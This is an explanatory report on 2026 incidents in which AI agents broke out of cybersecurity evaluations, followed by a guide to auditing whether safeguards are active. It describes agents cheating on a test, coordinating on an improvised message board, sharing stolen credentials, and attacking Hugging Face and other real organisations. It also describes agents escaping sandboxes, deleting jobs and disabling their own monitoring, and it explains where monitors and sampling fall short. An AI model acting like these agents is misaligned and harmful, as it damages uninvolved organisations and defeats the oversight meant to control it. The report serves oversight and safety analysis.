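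The agents were trying to cheat on the test. They suspected that Hugging Face held solutions, or clues to how the scoring worked. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

Most of the agents used an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The others used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly deployed model, with its cyber classifiers intentionally off, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack.

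### What customers' models had and these lacked

OpenAI's report describes three protections around its commercial models that were missing from the test.

| Protection | In OpenAI's products | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Detect dangerous hacking requests and block them before they reach the model | Off |
| System prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a task | In Codex, tells the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions | A shorter, generic prompt |
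| Automatic review | In a Codex mode that OpenAI recommends, a second model checks actions that need extra permission | None |

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and said it had run the test without classifiers to estimate the models' "maximal cyber capabilities". It also said the models were less likely than usual to refuse hacking tasks.

A classifier that blocks hacking would have blocked the test, so OpenAI had to leave it off. OpenAI had less reason to omit the other protections, because a model can follow an instruction to leave other companies' systems alone and still attack the program in its task. A monitor that only alerts staff doesn't have to affect the score either.

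OpenAI already had a suitable monitor for other internal work. Earlier in 2026, a model built for very long tasks had worked around its sandbox to post a result on a public website, against its user's instruction to post only to an internal channel. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company suspended access to the model and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it published this account on 20 July, so the monitor probably existed when the attack on Hugging Face began. On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that these safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the ExploitGym test.

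OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working. The company had used them mainly on its employees' coding agents and much less on research such as this test.

Protection varies among customers too. Developer documentation from OpenAI describes a system that monitors covered models for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. What the system does depends on how a request reaches the model:

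- On the Responses API, it can stop a conversation if the developer uses certain features that let OpenAI link one step to the next.
- On the same API without those features, it can send alerts but does not stop the conversation automatically.
- On the Chat Completions API, it does not monitor requests, although other safety checks still apply.

### Warnings that OpenAI saw

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

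| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules. | The significance did not reach the people who later led the July response. |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity in the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents. | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. |
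| 5 July | After a shared service failed, responders found signs that someone had taken administrator control of it. | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity. | OpenAI began stopping the tests and, a day later, linked its agents to the attack. |

The responders on 27 June had discovered that agents were using the shared service as a message board. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The rebuild happened to erase the board, but agents were back on the internet on 8 July and had created a new board by that evening.

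The early alerts may have been hard to interpret because agents in ExploitGym are meant to attack software, so signs of an attack inside the research network could have looked like part of the test. That explanation is much weaker for 5 July, because the shared service was not a target in the test and someone had plainly taken it over. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

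Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. It did not yet know that its models were responsible. The alert that led OpenAI to discover this came six days after the main attack ended.

More safeguards would have produced more warnings, but staff would still have had to act on them. On 27 June the monitoring worked, but someone decided to let the test continue.

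### What OpenAI's later tests can show

After the incident, OpenAI tested whether its ordinary safeguards would have made a difference. It built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. With the production harness and system prompt, this tendency could fall to less than 1% of its level with the simpler prompts that OpenAI uses for research models.

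OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on a set of recorded runs from the incident to see what it would have caught, similar to Volvo's test after the Uber crash. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of these runs. The company describes both results as preliminary.

The 1% figure is relative to a baseline, and OpenAI published neither the baseline nor the number of runs. If 2,000 of 10,000 runs (20%) compromised outside systems at baseline, for example, fewer than 20 (0.2%) would do so with the production set-up.

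Even a few agents looking for a way out could be dangerous, because in July a single agent that found working credentials shared them with all the others on the message board. But most of the agents active during the attack joined in soon after they found the board. With so few, the agents might never have found one another. The danger could therefore have fallen by more than the 99% drop in individual behaviour, or by less.

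OpenAI's report attributes the improvement to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another. The harness and prompt changed together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped running the internal research model that led the attack, so it must have used a different model for the experiments unless it ran them in the few days before then.

Another weakness of a replay is that the recorded agent can't respond to being stopped. A live agent might have tried another route, as OpenAI's long-running model did when a security scanner blocked it. But blocking one early action might have prevented everything that followed, so the reviewer may not have needed to catch every dangerous step. OpenAI did not report how often the reviewer flags harmless actions, which would affect whether researchers could work with it turned on.

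A model put back in the same situation with the safeguards on can respond to them, but it may not try the same thing again. OpenAI gave this warning about an earlier experiment of this kind with its long-running model. A run without trouble may therefore be partly luck, and it takes many runs to tell whether it was.

OpenAI's strongest claim is that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had since used what it learned from the incident to make this monitoring better at recognising such behaviour. Uber's replay of its updated driving software had the same problem. A fairer test would use the monitor as it was in early July, or the current one on an incident its designers had not studied.

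The results make it likely that OpenAI already had safeguards that would have reduced the danger, and that leaving them out of the test mattered. A drop of more than 99% is unlikely to be chance unless OpenAI made very few runs. The exact figures deserve less confidence, because OpenAI was assessing its own products after a public failure and Wijk and colleagues did not check the results. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well safeguards worked, and they did not see the company's report before it was published.

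### Anthropic's incidents

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began looking for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The company found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500.

Irregular, an outside company, supplied the test environment. Claude's task in each test was to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environment connected to it. Claude could therefore reach real systems without breaking out of the environment.

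- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. It was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Claude then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

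The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic's first search had missed some records. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January 2026 during a test of an early Claude Opus 4.6. The wider search covered about 481 million records. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no other incident as serious.

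The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse. They still had their safety training, since Anthropic was not using the "helpful-only" versions it sometimes tests.

That training was not enough. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the prompts had wrongly told Claude that it was offline. By September it had concluded instead that the models had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model, which had stopped by itself in the original run, continued in most of the repeats.

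Anthropic also tested which of its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it found first.

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers from Claude Fable 5, a public model | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode, which block dangerous actions | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Catch this behaviour reliably, according to Anthropic |
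| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the others |

These are also in-house tests of known incidents, though they are more credible because Anthropic published two partial failures. In the case that the reasoning monitors missed, Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. OpenAI's agents often wrote openly that they were cheating, which made the cheating much easier to detect. A monitor that works on them may fail on a model that has reached a false conclusion about its situation.

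In August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It had begun a company-wide security effort in April and had also expanded its monitoring of internal coding agents, but it wrote that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside companies. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it checked only a sample of the records afterwards.

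OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. Both companies focused mostly on the agents that helped their employees write code, and less on tests in which they had asked agents to attack things.

### The case for testing without safeguards

A test with a classifier on measures the model and the classifier together. If a model could complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks and a classifier blocked it on 55 of those, it would score 5, and the company couldn't tell whether the model was weak or the classifier was blocking a strong one. The difference matters because attackers find ways around classifiers, and someone who stole the model could run it without one. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the results of tests without safeguards to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

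This is a convincing reason to remove anything that would stop the model from attempting the task, but not to remove monitoring or rules about which systems are off limits. A long production prompt might affect the score, but a short research prompt can still name the permitted targets, which none of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents did. Anthropic now separates the two kinds of protection. Its outside testers still receive models with reduced cyber safeguards, but they must monitor each run as it happens and end it if the model goes beyond its permitted targets.

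Testing without safeguards also makes containment of the test environment more important. Anthropic wrote that the practice is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Similarly, Uber's testing was safe only if the operator could make up for the disabled braking. Testers may not have enough time to check the containment. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios for *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) that outside evaluators once had about five weeks with a model before its release and now sometimes have only five days.

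Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the AI policy think tank GovAI, warned in September that companies often run their most powerful models internally with key safeguards off, and that published safety tests may not reflect how people use the models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan said that missing safeguards were "potentially a factor" in some recent incidents, but did not name any of those incidents.

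Their objection applies to tests that predict how a model will behave in use, but not to tests of maximum capability, which are supposed to show the worst case. Behaviour in use depends on the prompt, the tools, the length of the task and the other agents the model interacts with. Results from a product with every safeguard on poorly predict how the same model will behave when it works inside the laboratory for days without them.

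If the figure from OpenAI's own experiment is right, a model's tendency to compromise outside systems can be more than 100 times as strong under a research set-up as under a production one. A company that published only the production result would understate the risk from its internal work.

Both companies have also acknowledged that their tests missed important behaviour. OpenAI wrote that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that could not be solved within its limits and that gave mixed signals about whether the systems were real.

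Some of GovAI's criticism is about trust, and on that the labs' record is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both stated in their first announcements that safeguards had been off, but those announcements came after the incidents, too late for outsiders to question the arrangement beforehand.

### Filters that blocked the investigators

Safeguards on commercial models also hindered Hugging Face's response. Its staff wanted AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading commercial models, which meant submitting large amounts of the attackers' code and commands. The providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

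The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers, which kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company. The analysis took hours, when it would normally have taken days.

The attacking agents faced no such filter, so the safeguards restricted only the defenders. Hugging Face nevertheless wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own systems before an attack. Providers can help by approving security teams in advance, since an exemption that takes days to arrange is of little use in an emergency. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders after the incident.

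### Bringing protection into the tests

Both companies have since added protections that can stay on during a capability test. OpenAI is extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluation, and aims to cover every case in which a model can use tools. Staff now receive the most serious alerts at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Under that rule, the responders on 27 June would have been expected to pause the test unless they could show that the alert was false.

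OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra after the incident. Its safety overview for that model also describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use.

Anthropic built a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed and that each task has a solution. Prompts should now tell the model "You should not access the internet", or something similar, instead of stating that it has no access. If the environment is misconfigured, the instruction still applies, whereas a false statement can lead the model to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

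These rules cover tests with deliberately reduced safeguards. Employees can also start an agent with weaker protections by mistake. In August, Anthropic was building controls to prevent that, which would make the safer set-up the default for internal work.

Monitoring can become less effective even when it is on. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out their tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

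## How an auditor can tell whether a safeguard is active

Accountants and chemical engineers checked whether protections worked in practice long before AI agents existed. Their methods suit AI systems well if auditors allow for how quickly software changes.

### Audits, proof tests and bypass records

Companies listed on US stock markets need controls that keep errors and fraud out of their accounts, such as a rule that a second manager must approve every payment above $10,000. AS 2201, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), requires auditors to test both a control's design, meaning whether it would prevent or catch a serious error if competent people followed it, and its operating effectiveness, meaning whether people do follow it. Even if the payment rule is well designed, an auditor who checks 40 payments may find that managers approved six of them after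 the money had been sent.

The standard also ranks kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and independently repeating the control. An auditor may never rely only on asking staff.

SOC 2 reports, which cloud companies commission to reassure their customers, come in two types. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, usually between three months and a year, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures. Even a Type 2 report may not show whether an optional safeguard is active. It normally lists the controls that customers must operate themselves, such as two-step login that each customer has to turn on, but the auditor doesn't test whether customers use them.

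In chemical plants and refineries, a valve that shuts off the flow when pressure gets too high may sit idle for years, and nobody will notice that it has jammed until they need it. The international standard IEC 61511 therefore requires periodic proof tests, in which staff operate the safety system to reveal hidden faults. If faults appear at a steady rate and each test finds them all, the average chance that the valve is broken when needed is roughly the yearly fault rate × the years between tests ÷ 2. With a yearly fault rate of 2%, that is 1% for yearly tests and 5% for tests every five years.

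Staff also bypass safety systems, for example to repair a sensor without shutting down the plant. Under IEC 61511 they need authorisation and must record each bypass in a log. A bypass of five days a year makes the valve unavailable 1.4% of the time, which is more than the unavailability from hidden faults when the valve is tested yearly. Uber's test cars ran with a safety system bypassed on every self-driving trip.

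### A filter that was off for eleven months

AI companies need similar checks, as a case at Anthropic shows. The company pays outside vendors for people who converse with its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological-weapons classifiers that should have blocked dangerous requests did not run on any of these conversations. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

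A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anyone looking for warnings would have found none and could have been reassured by that. Anthropic published its first assessment of its models' catastrophic risks in February 2026, while both were still off, and did not consider these platforms.

Anthropic later had a model search the saved conversations. It flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from the company's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is reassuring if the model flagged the right conversations. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely to exist.

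The classifiers had passed every stage up to release, and they worked on other traffic. An auditor who read the policy, tested the public app and checked the list of flags would have missed the problem.

### A procedure for AI systems

The steps below are ordered so that each one can expose a mistake in the ones before it.

| Step | What a good result proves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| List every path, including internal use and partners' tests | Which activity the audit covers | Nobody may remember a path that has no owner or no logs. |
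| Install the product, change nothing and record what is on | What a new customer gets | Existing customers may have older settings. |
| Read the live settings on each path | What is switched on at that moment | Other software may override a setting. |
| Send harmless test cases that should trigger the safeguard | The safeguard runs on that path and reacts | It may catch the test case and miss a real attack. |
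| Measure coverage from logs | How much activity it covered over a period | Activity that leaves no log drops out of the count. |
| Follow a flag until someone acts on it | Warnings lead to a response | Staff may respond faster when they expect a test. |
| Find who can turn it off, and whether the system records it | How easily the protection could disappear | The person who turns off the safeguard may also control the log. |
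| Repeat after updates | The earlier results still hold | A partner may change its own set-up without telling anyone. |

The auditor should ask each team for its paths, then compare the answers with records kept for other purposes. Every use of a model consumes computing time that has to be paid for, and most uses need a login key, so billing records and lists of issued keys can reveal paths the teams left out. A key that belongs to no listed path is worth investigating. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had obtained such a key through a flaw in a vendor platform and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could access Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers.

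Partners' tests belong on the list because they can affect people outside the test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in July 2026 with internet access deliberately on and cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An audit of Anthropic's public products would not have covered those runs.

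Live settings are better evidence than documentation, which misled the airlines that read Boeing's manual. Even a live setting proves little until the auditor has seen the safeguard react. Virus scanners all recognise a harmless file called the EICAR test file and treat it as malware, so an administrator can check that a scanner is running without handling a real virus. Similarly, an AI company could train its classifiers to flag an agreed nonsense phrase and send that phrase through every request path each day. To test a sandbox, the auditor can ask the agent inside it to open a web address that the auditor controls and see whether the request arrives.

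A language model may refuse a test case by itself, so a blocked case doesn't show that the filter is active. To find out, the auditor can look for the filter's own record of the block, or send the same case with the filter off to see whether the model answers. Blocking the agreed phrase shows only that the classifier is connected. To estimate how well it works, the auditor needs realistic attacks that the classifier's developers haven't seen.

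Before partners test models with reduced cyber safeguards, Anthropic now asks them to have the model inspect the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This can reveal an open route that a checklist missed, though a model that fails to escape once may succeed in a later run.

To measure coverage, the auditor divides the number of sessions in which the safeguard ran by the total number of sessions on that path. The two counts should come from different systems. If both come from the safeguard's own log, a session that bypassed it is missing from both, and coverage always looks like 100%. Billing records would have included Anthropic's 133 million exchanges even though the classifiers had logged no flags for them.

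People can also defeat a working safeguard by failing to act on its alerts. When Anthropic's monitors flagged faulty training tasks, reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after an alert. An auditor can trigger an unannounced alert on a weekend night and time the response, then read a sample of old alerts to see what staff did about them.

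Software, as well as people, can now turn a safeguard off. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. Old instructions caused the agent to start further agents with an option that skips permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Neither the employee's usage nor the extra agents were monitored, so the company learned of the problem only from the missing jobs. It believes the agent made a mistake but has no record to confirm this. In the four personal agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the code that controls access to files runs with the same privileges as the code that handles incoming messages. An attacker who takes over the message-handling code may therefore be able to get around the file access controls.

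The auditing standard AS 2201 lets auditors rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if they can verify that the program hasn't changed and that the company controls changes properly. AI products rarely stay the same long enough for this to work. After Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a bug weakened one of its protections against copying the model, on one product and for only a few days. A yearly audit would probably have missed the bug, but an automatic test after every release might have caught it.

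### How many sessions to check

An auditor can't read a million sessions but can draw a random sample. Suppose a share p of sessions lacks the safeguard. The chance that n randomly chosen sessions all have it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If all 300 sampled sessions have the safeguard, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of sessions on that path lack it.

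| To rule out a gap larger than | Sessions needed, all with the safeguard |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A sample of 300 sessions is about as informative for ten million sessions as for ten thousand, because the sample's size matters far more than the total. If one of the 300 lacks the safeguard, the upper bound on the share of unprotected sessions rises to about 1.6%, and the auditor has to report that figure instead of drawing another sample. When 1% of sessions are unprotected, a sample of 300 misses them all only about 5% of the time, but an auditor who drew ten samples would get at least one that did about 40% of the time.

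The rule also assumes that each session is a separate piece of evidence. If one administrator chooses the settings for a whole company, 300 sessions from ten companies reveal little more than ten administrators' choices. The auditor should then sample companies rather than sessions. The bound doesn't hold at all for a sample of files that people chose to make public, like the OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub.

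A sample of all traffic can easily miss a small path. If one path carries 0.5% of sessions and has no protection, a sample of 300 will include none of its sessions 22% of the time. Sampling 300 sessions from each path solves this, but only for paths the auditor knows about. Larger samples from those paths don't show whether the safeguard is active on the others.

Anthropic's first search for break-ins during its hacking tests had this weakness, because it left out the records that contained the fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company noticed those records only while gathering material for METR. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked which periods, models and kinds of test the original search had covered, which is worth asking about any large sample.

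### An invented audit

Tarnbrook and all the figures in this example are invented. The company sells a coding agent and advertises that "every session runs in a sandbox with no network access". An auditor checks whether this was true in September.

Tarnbrook's product team lists three paths. The auditor compares the list with the billing records and finds a fourth, the company's own engineers.

| Path | Sessions in September | Sampled sessions with the sandbox on |
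|---|---|---|
| Desktop app | 700,000 | 300 of 300 |
| Command-line tool | 250,000 | 288 of 300 |
| Partners' software | 45,000 | 0 of 300 |
| Internal use | 5,000 | No records |

In the 12 unprotected command-line sessions, users had turned the sandbox off with a documented option. Partners connect their own harnesses to Tarnbrook's model, and those harnesses don't include the sandbox.

The auditor then installs the desktop app on a clean computer and asks the agent to fetch a page from a web address the auditor controls. The sandbox blocks all 20 attempts the agent makes with a shell command, but the page arrives every time the agent uses the app's built-in browser, because the browser runs outside the sandbox.

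Tarnbrook's change log shows a gap that the sample missed. On 14 September, an engineer turned off the sandbox for all desktop users for six hours to deal with an outage. If sessions were spread evenly through the month, about 5,800 desktop sessions (0.8%) ran without it. A random sample of 300 sessions will miss a gap of that size about 8% of the time. The 1% bound was correct, but the log also shows exactly when the sandbox was off and who turned it off.

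Putting the paths together, the desktop app contributes 70% × 99.2% and the command-line tool 25% × 96%, for a total of about 93% of sessions. The auditor writes:

> The advertised claim is false. In September the sandbox was on in about 93% of sessions. It was off in all sampled sessions from partners' software, in about 4% of sampled command-line sessions, and for every desktop user during six hours on 14 September. In the desktop app, the sandbox blocked all 20 test downloads made by shell command, but it does not cover the built-in browser. Tarnbrook keeps no records of internal use, so we reached no conclusion about it.

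The 93% is a share of sessions, but the coverage formula is based on the share of harmful activity, which may be different. The engineers account for only 0.5% of sessions, but their agents may have access to every customer's data, so Tarnbrook should probably fix the missing internal records before it deals with the command-line users.

Much of the confusion about claims like Tarnbrook's comes from using one word for different amounts of evidence. An auditor can use three labels to distinguish these amounts.

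| Label | Evidence needed | Model wording |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The safeguard works in the released product once someone turns it on. | "Version 4 includes a sandbox, which users can turn on. We did not check how many have." |
| Enabled | The auditor has read the live setting on a named path and date. | "On 3 September the sandbox was on by default in new installations of the desktop app. We did not test whether it works." |
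| Tested in use | The auditor has triggered the safeguard on that path and measured its coverage over a period. | "In September the sandbox was on in all 300 randomly sampled desktop sessions and blocked 20 of 20 test downloads by shell command. We did not test other paths." |

Each sentence includes what the auditor did not check. Without that part, most readers will assume that "enabled" means enabled everywhere.

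### What AI companies disclose now

Companies publish a lot about how their safeguards are designed and much less about what they cover. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an exception, with an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models. ai.rud.is summarises what share of each kind of internal traffic the automated monitors read.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
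|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning by agents in common harnesses | Output only | All |
| Extended reasoning that shows signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls with a significant effect, by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other API traffic that shows signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

An auditor needs figures like these, but few companies publish them. At the 0.2% rate, if the monitor picks records independently, each harmful record has a 1 in 500 chance of being read, and a model would have to produce about 350 of them before the monitor was more likely than not to read one. That rate is high enough for estimating how common a behaviour is, but too low for catching a rare and serious one. According to ai.rud.is, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment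 risk were all in the category monitored at 0.2%.

Monitoring also missed some agent use entirely. Anthropic acknowledges that people inside the company have simple ways to turn monitoring off, but describes these methods only in the unpublished version of the report. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system in February and March and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them.

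In October, METR reviewed the report's chapter on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

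The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In the terms of AS 2201, they inspected a document and did not retest the monitoring themselves. Their reliance on evidence written by Anthropic makes their doubts more telling, but it also means the review can't establish how much of Anthropic's activity the monitors actually covered.

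System cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, are less useful for this purpose. In February 2026, Anthropic distinguished them from risk reports by saying that system cards mainly cover what a model can do. A system card often mentions that a test of dangerous abilities used a version with reduced safeguards, but it rarely lists which safeguards are on for each path to the finished product. This matters for models such as Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have identical weights. A test result for the weights applies to both, but the risk of misuse differs because Fable 5 ships with classifiers that block more. A system card could fix most of this problem by stating, beside each result, the harness, the system prompt, the network access and the safeguards that were on.

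Auditors can start with specific claims about safeguards while researchers work on broader claims about risk. For example, a company could have disproved the claim "this classifier runs on all contractor traffic" in an afternoon with one test message. Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, thinks that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, and that outsiders should concentrate on producing evidence. That argument is persuasive for a claim such as "the risk of catastrophe is low", which depends on unsettled science, but much less so for the claim about the classifier.

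### Who gets to look, and what they may publish

The terms for outside assessors changed quickly in late 2026. METR had already run a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Like a SOC 2 Type 2 report, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered a fixed period, which was one month. However, it assessed the companies' overall risk and did not certify individual controls. The companies had to approve what METR disclosed.

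| Assessment | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither. |
| METR at Anthropic, terms announced 15 October | Six people with access close to that of employees | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions. |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, terms announced in November | An agreed scope for each assessor | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. |

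*An update on independent evaluators* sets out Anthropic's terms, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out OpenAI's. Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators.

The first results under closer access came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

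The new terms are not necessarily worse than the old ones. The October review contained no redactions partly because METR had seen so little. METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

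Others doubt that METR can be a real check. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) points out that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that METR shares a building with some of those employees. Accountants with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR had disclosed the ties itself, and its published doubts about Anthropic's monitoring are some evidence that it can still criticize the company. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic's arrangement with METR is voluntary, while a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

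When an assessor is only checking whether safeguards are on, a repeatable test can partly make up for carelessness or friendliness toward the company. Two assessors who send the same test message through the same path should get the same result, so a second team could catch a wrong result from the first. This requires the first assessor to publish its method and the company to give more than one team access.

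### What European law requires

From 11 December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of most hardware and software sold in the EU to supply it with a "secure by default configuration" and to let users reset the product to its original state. Where automatic security updates are appropriate, they must be on by default, with an easy way to opt out. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a tailor-made product.

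The Act does not list which settings must be on. Manufacturers decide using a risk assessment, guided by technical standards, so an auditor will still have to judge whether a particular default is secure. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act generally excludes purely online services, so it applies more clearly to an AI agent that a company sells for people to install than to a chatbot they use through a website. It also excludes open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Because the Act deals with cybersecurity, it would not require a chatbot to filter violent content or a laboratory to keep its biological classifiers on.

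The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to addressing those questions. Companies can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against developers of such models since August 2026. Under the code's safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, signatories commit to safeguards that withstand attempts to defeat them, taking into account how they release the model. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, which must describe the safeguards, their limitations, and how they differ between the versions the company sells or uses.

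That last item is the most useful for an auditor, because a company has to compare its versions before it can describe the differences. But the code does not require a measured coverage figure for each path, so a company could describe its classifiers accurately, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and leave out a path it had forgotten.

### Does publishing configurations help attackers?

A company that reports which paths lack a filter also tells attackers which paths to target. Anthropic gave another reason for withholding the ways to disable its monitoring. Published text ends up in search indexes and model training data, so a future model could learn from the report how to avoid being monitored.

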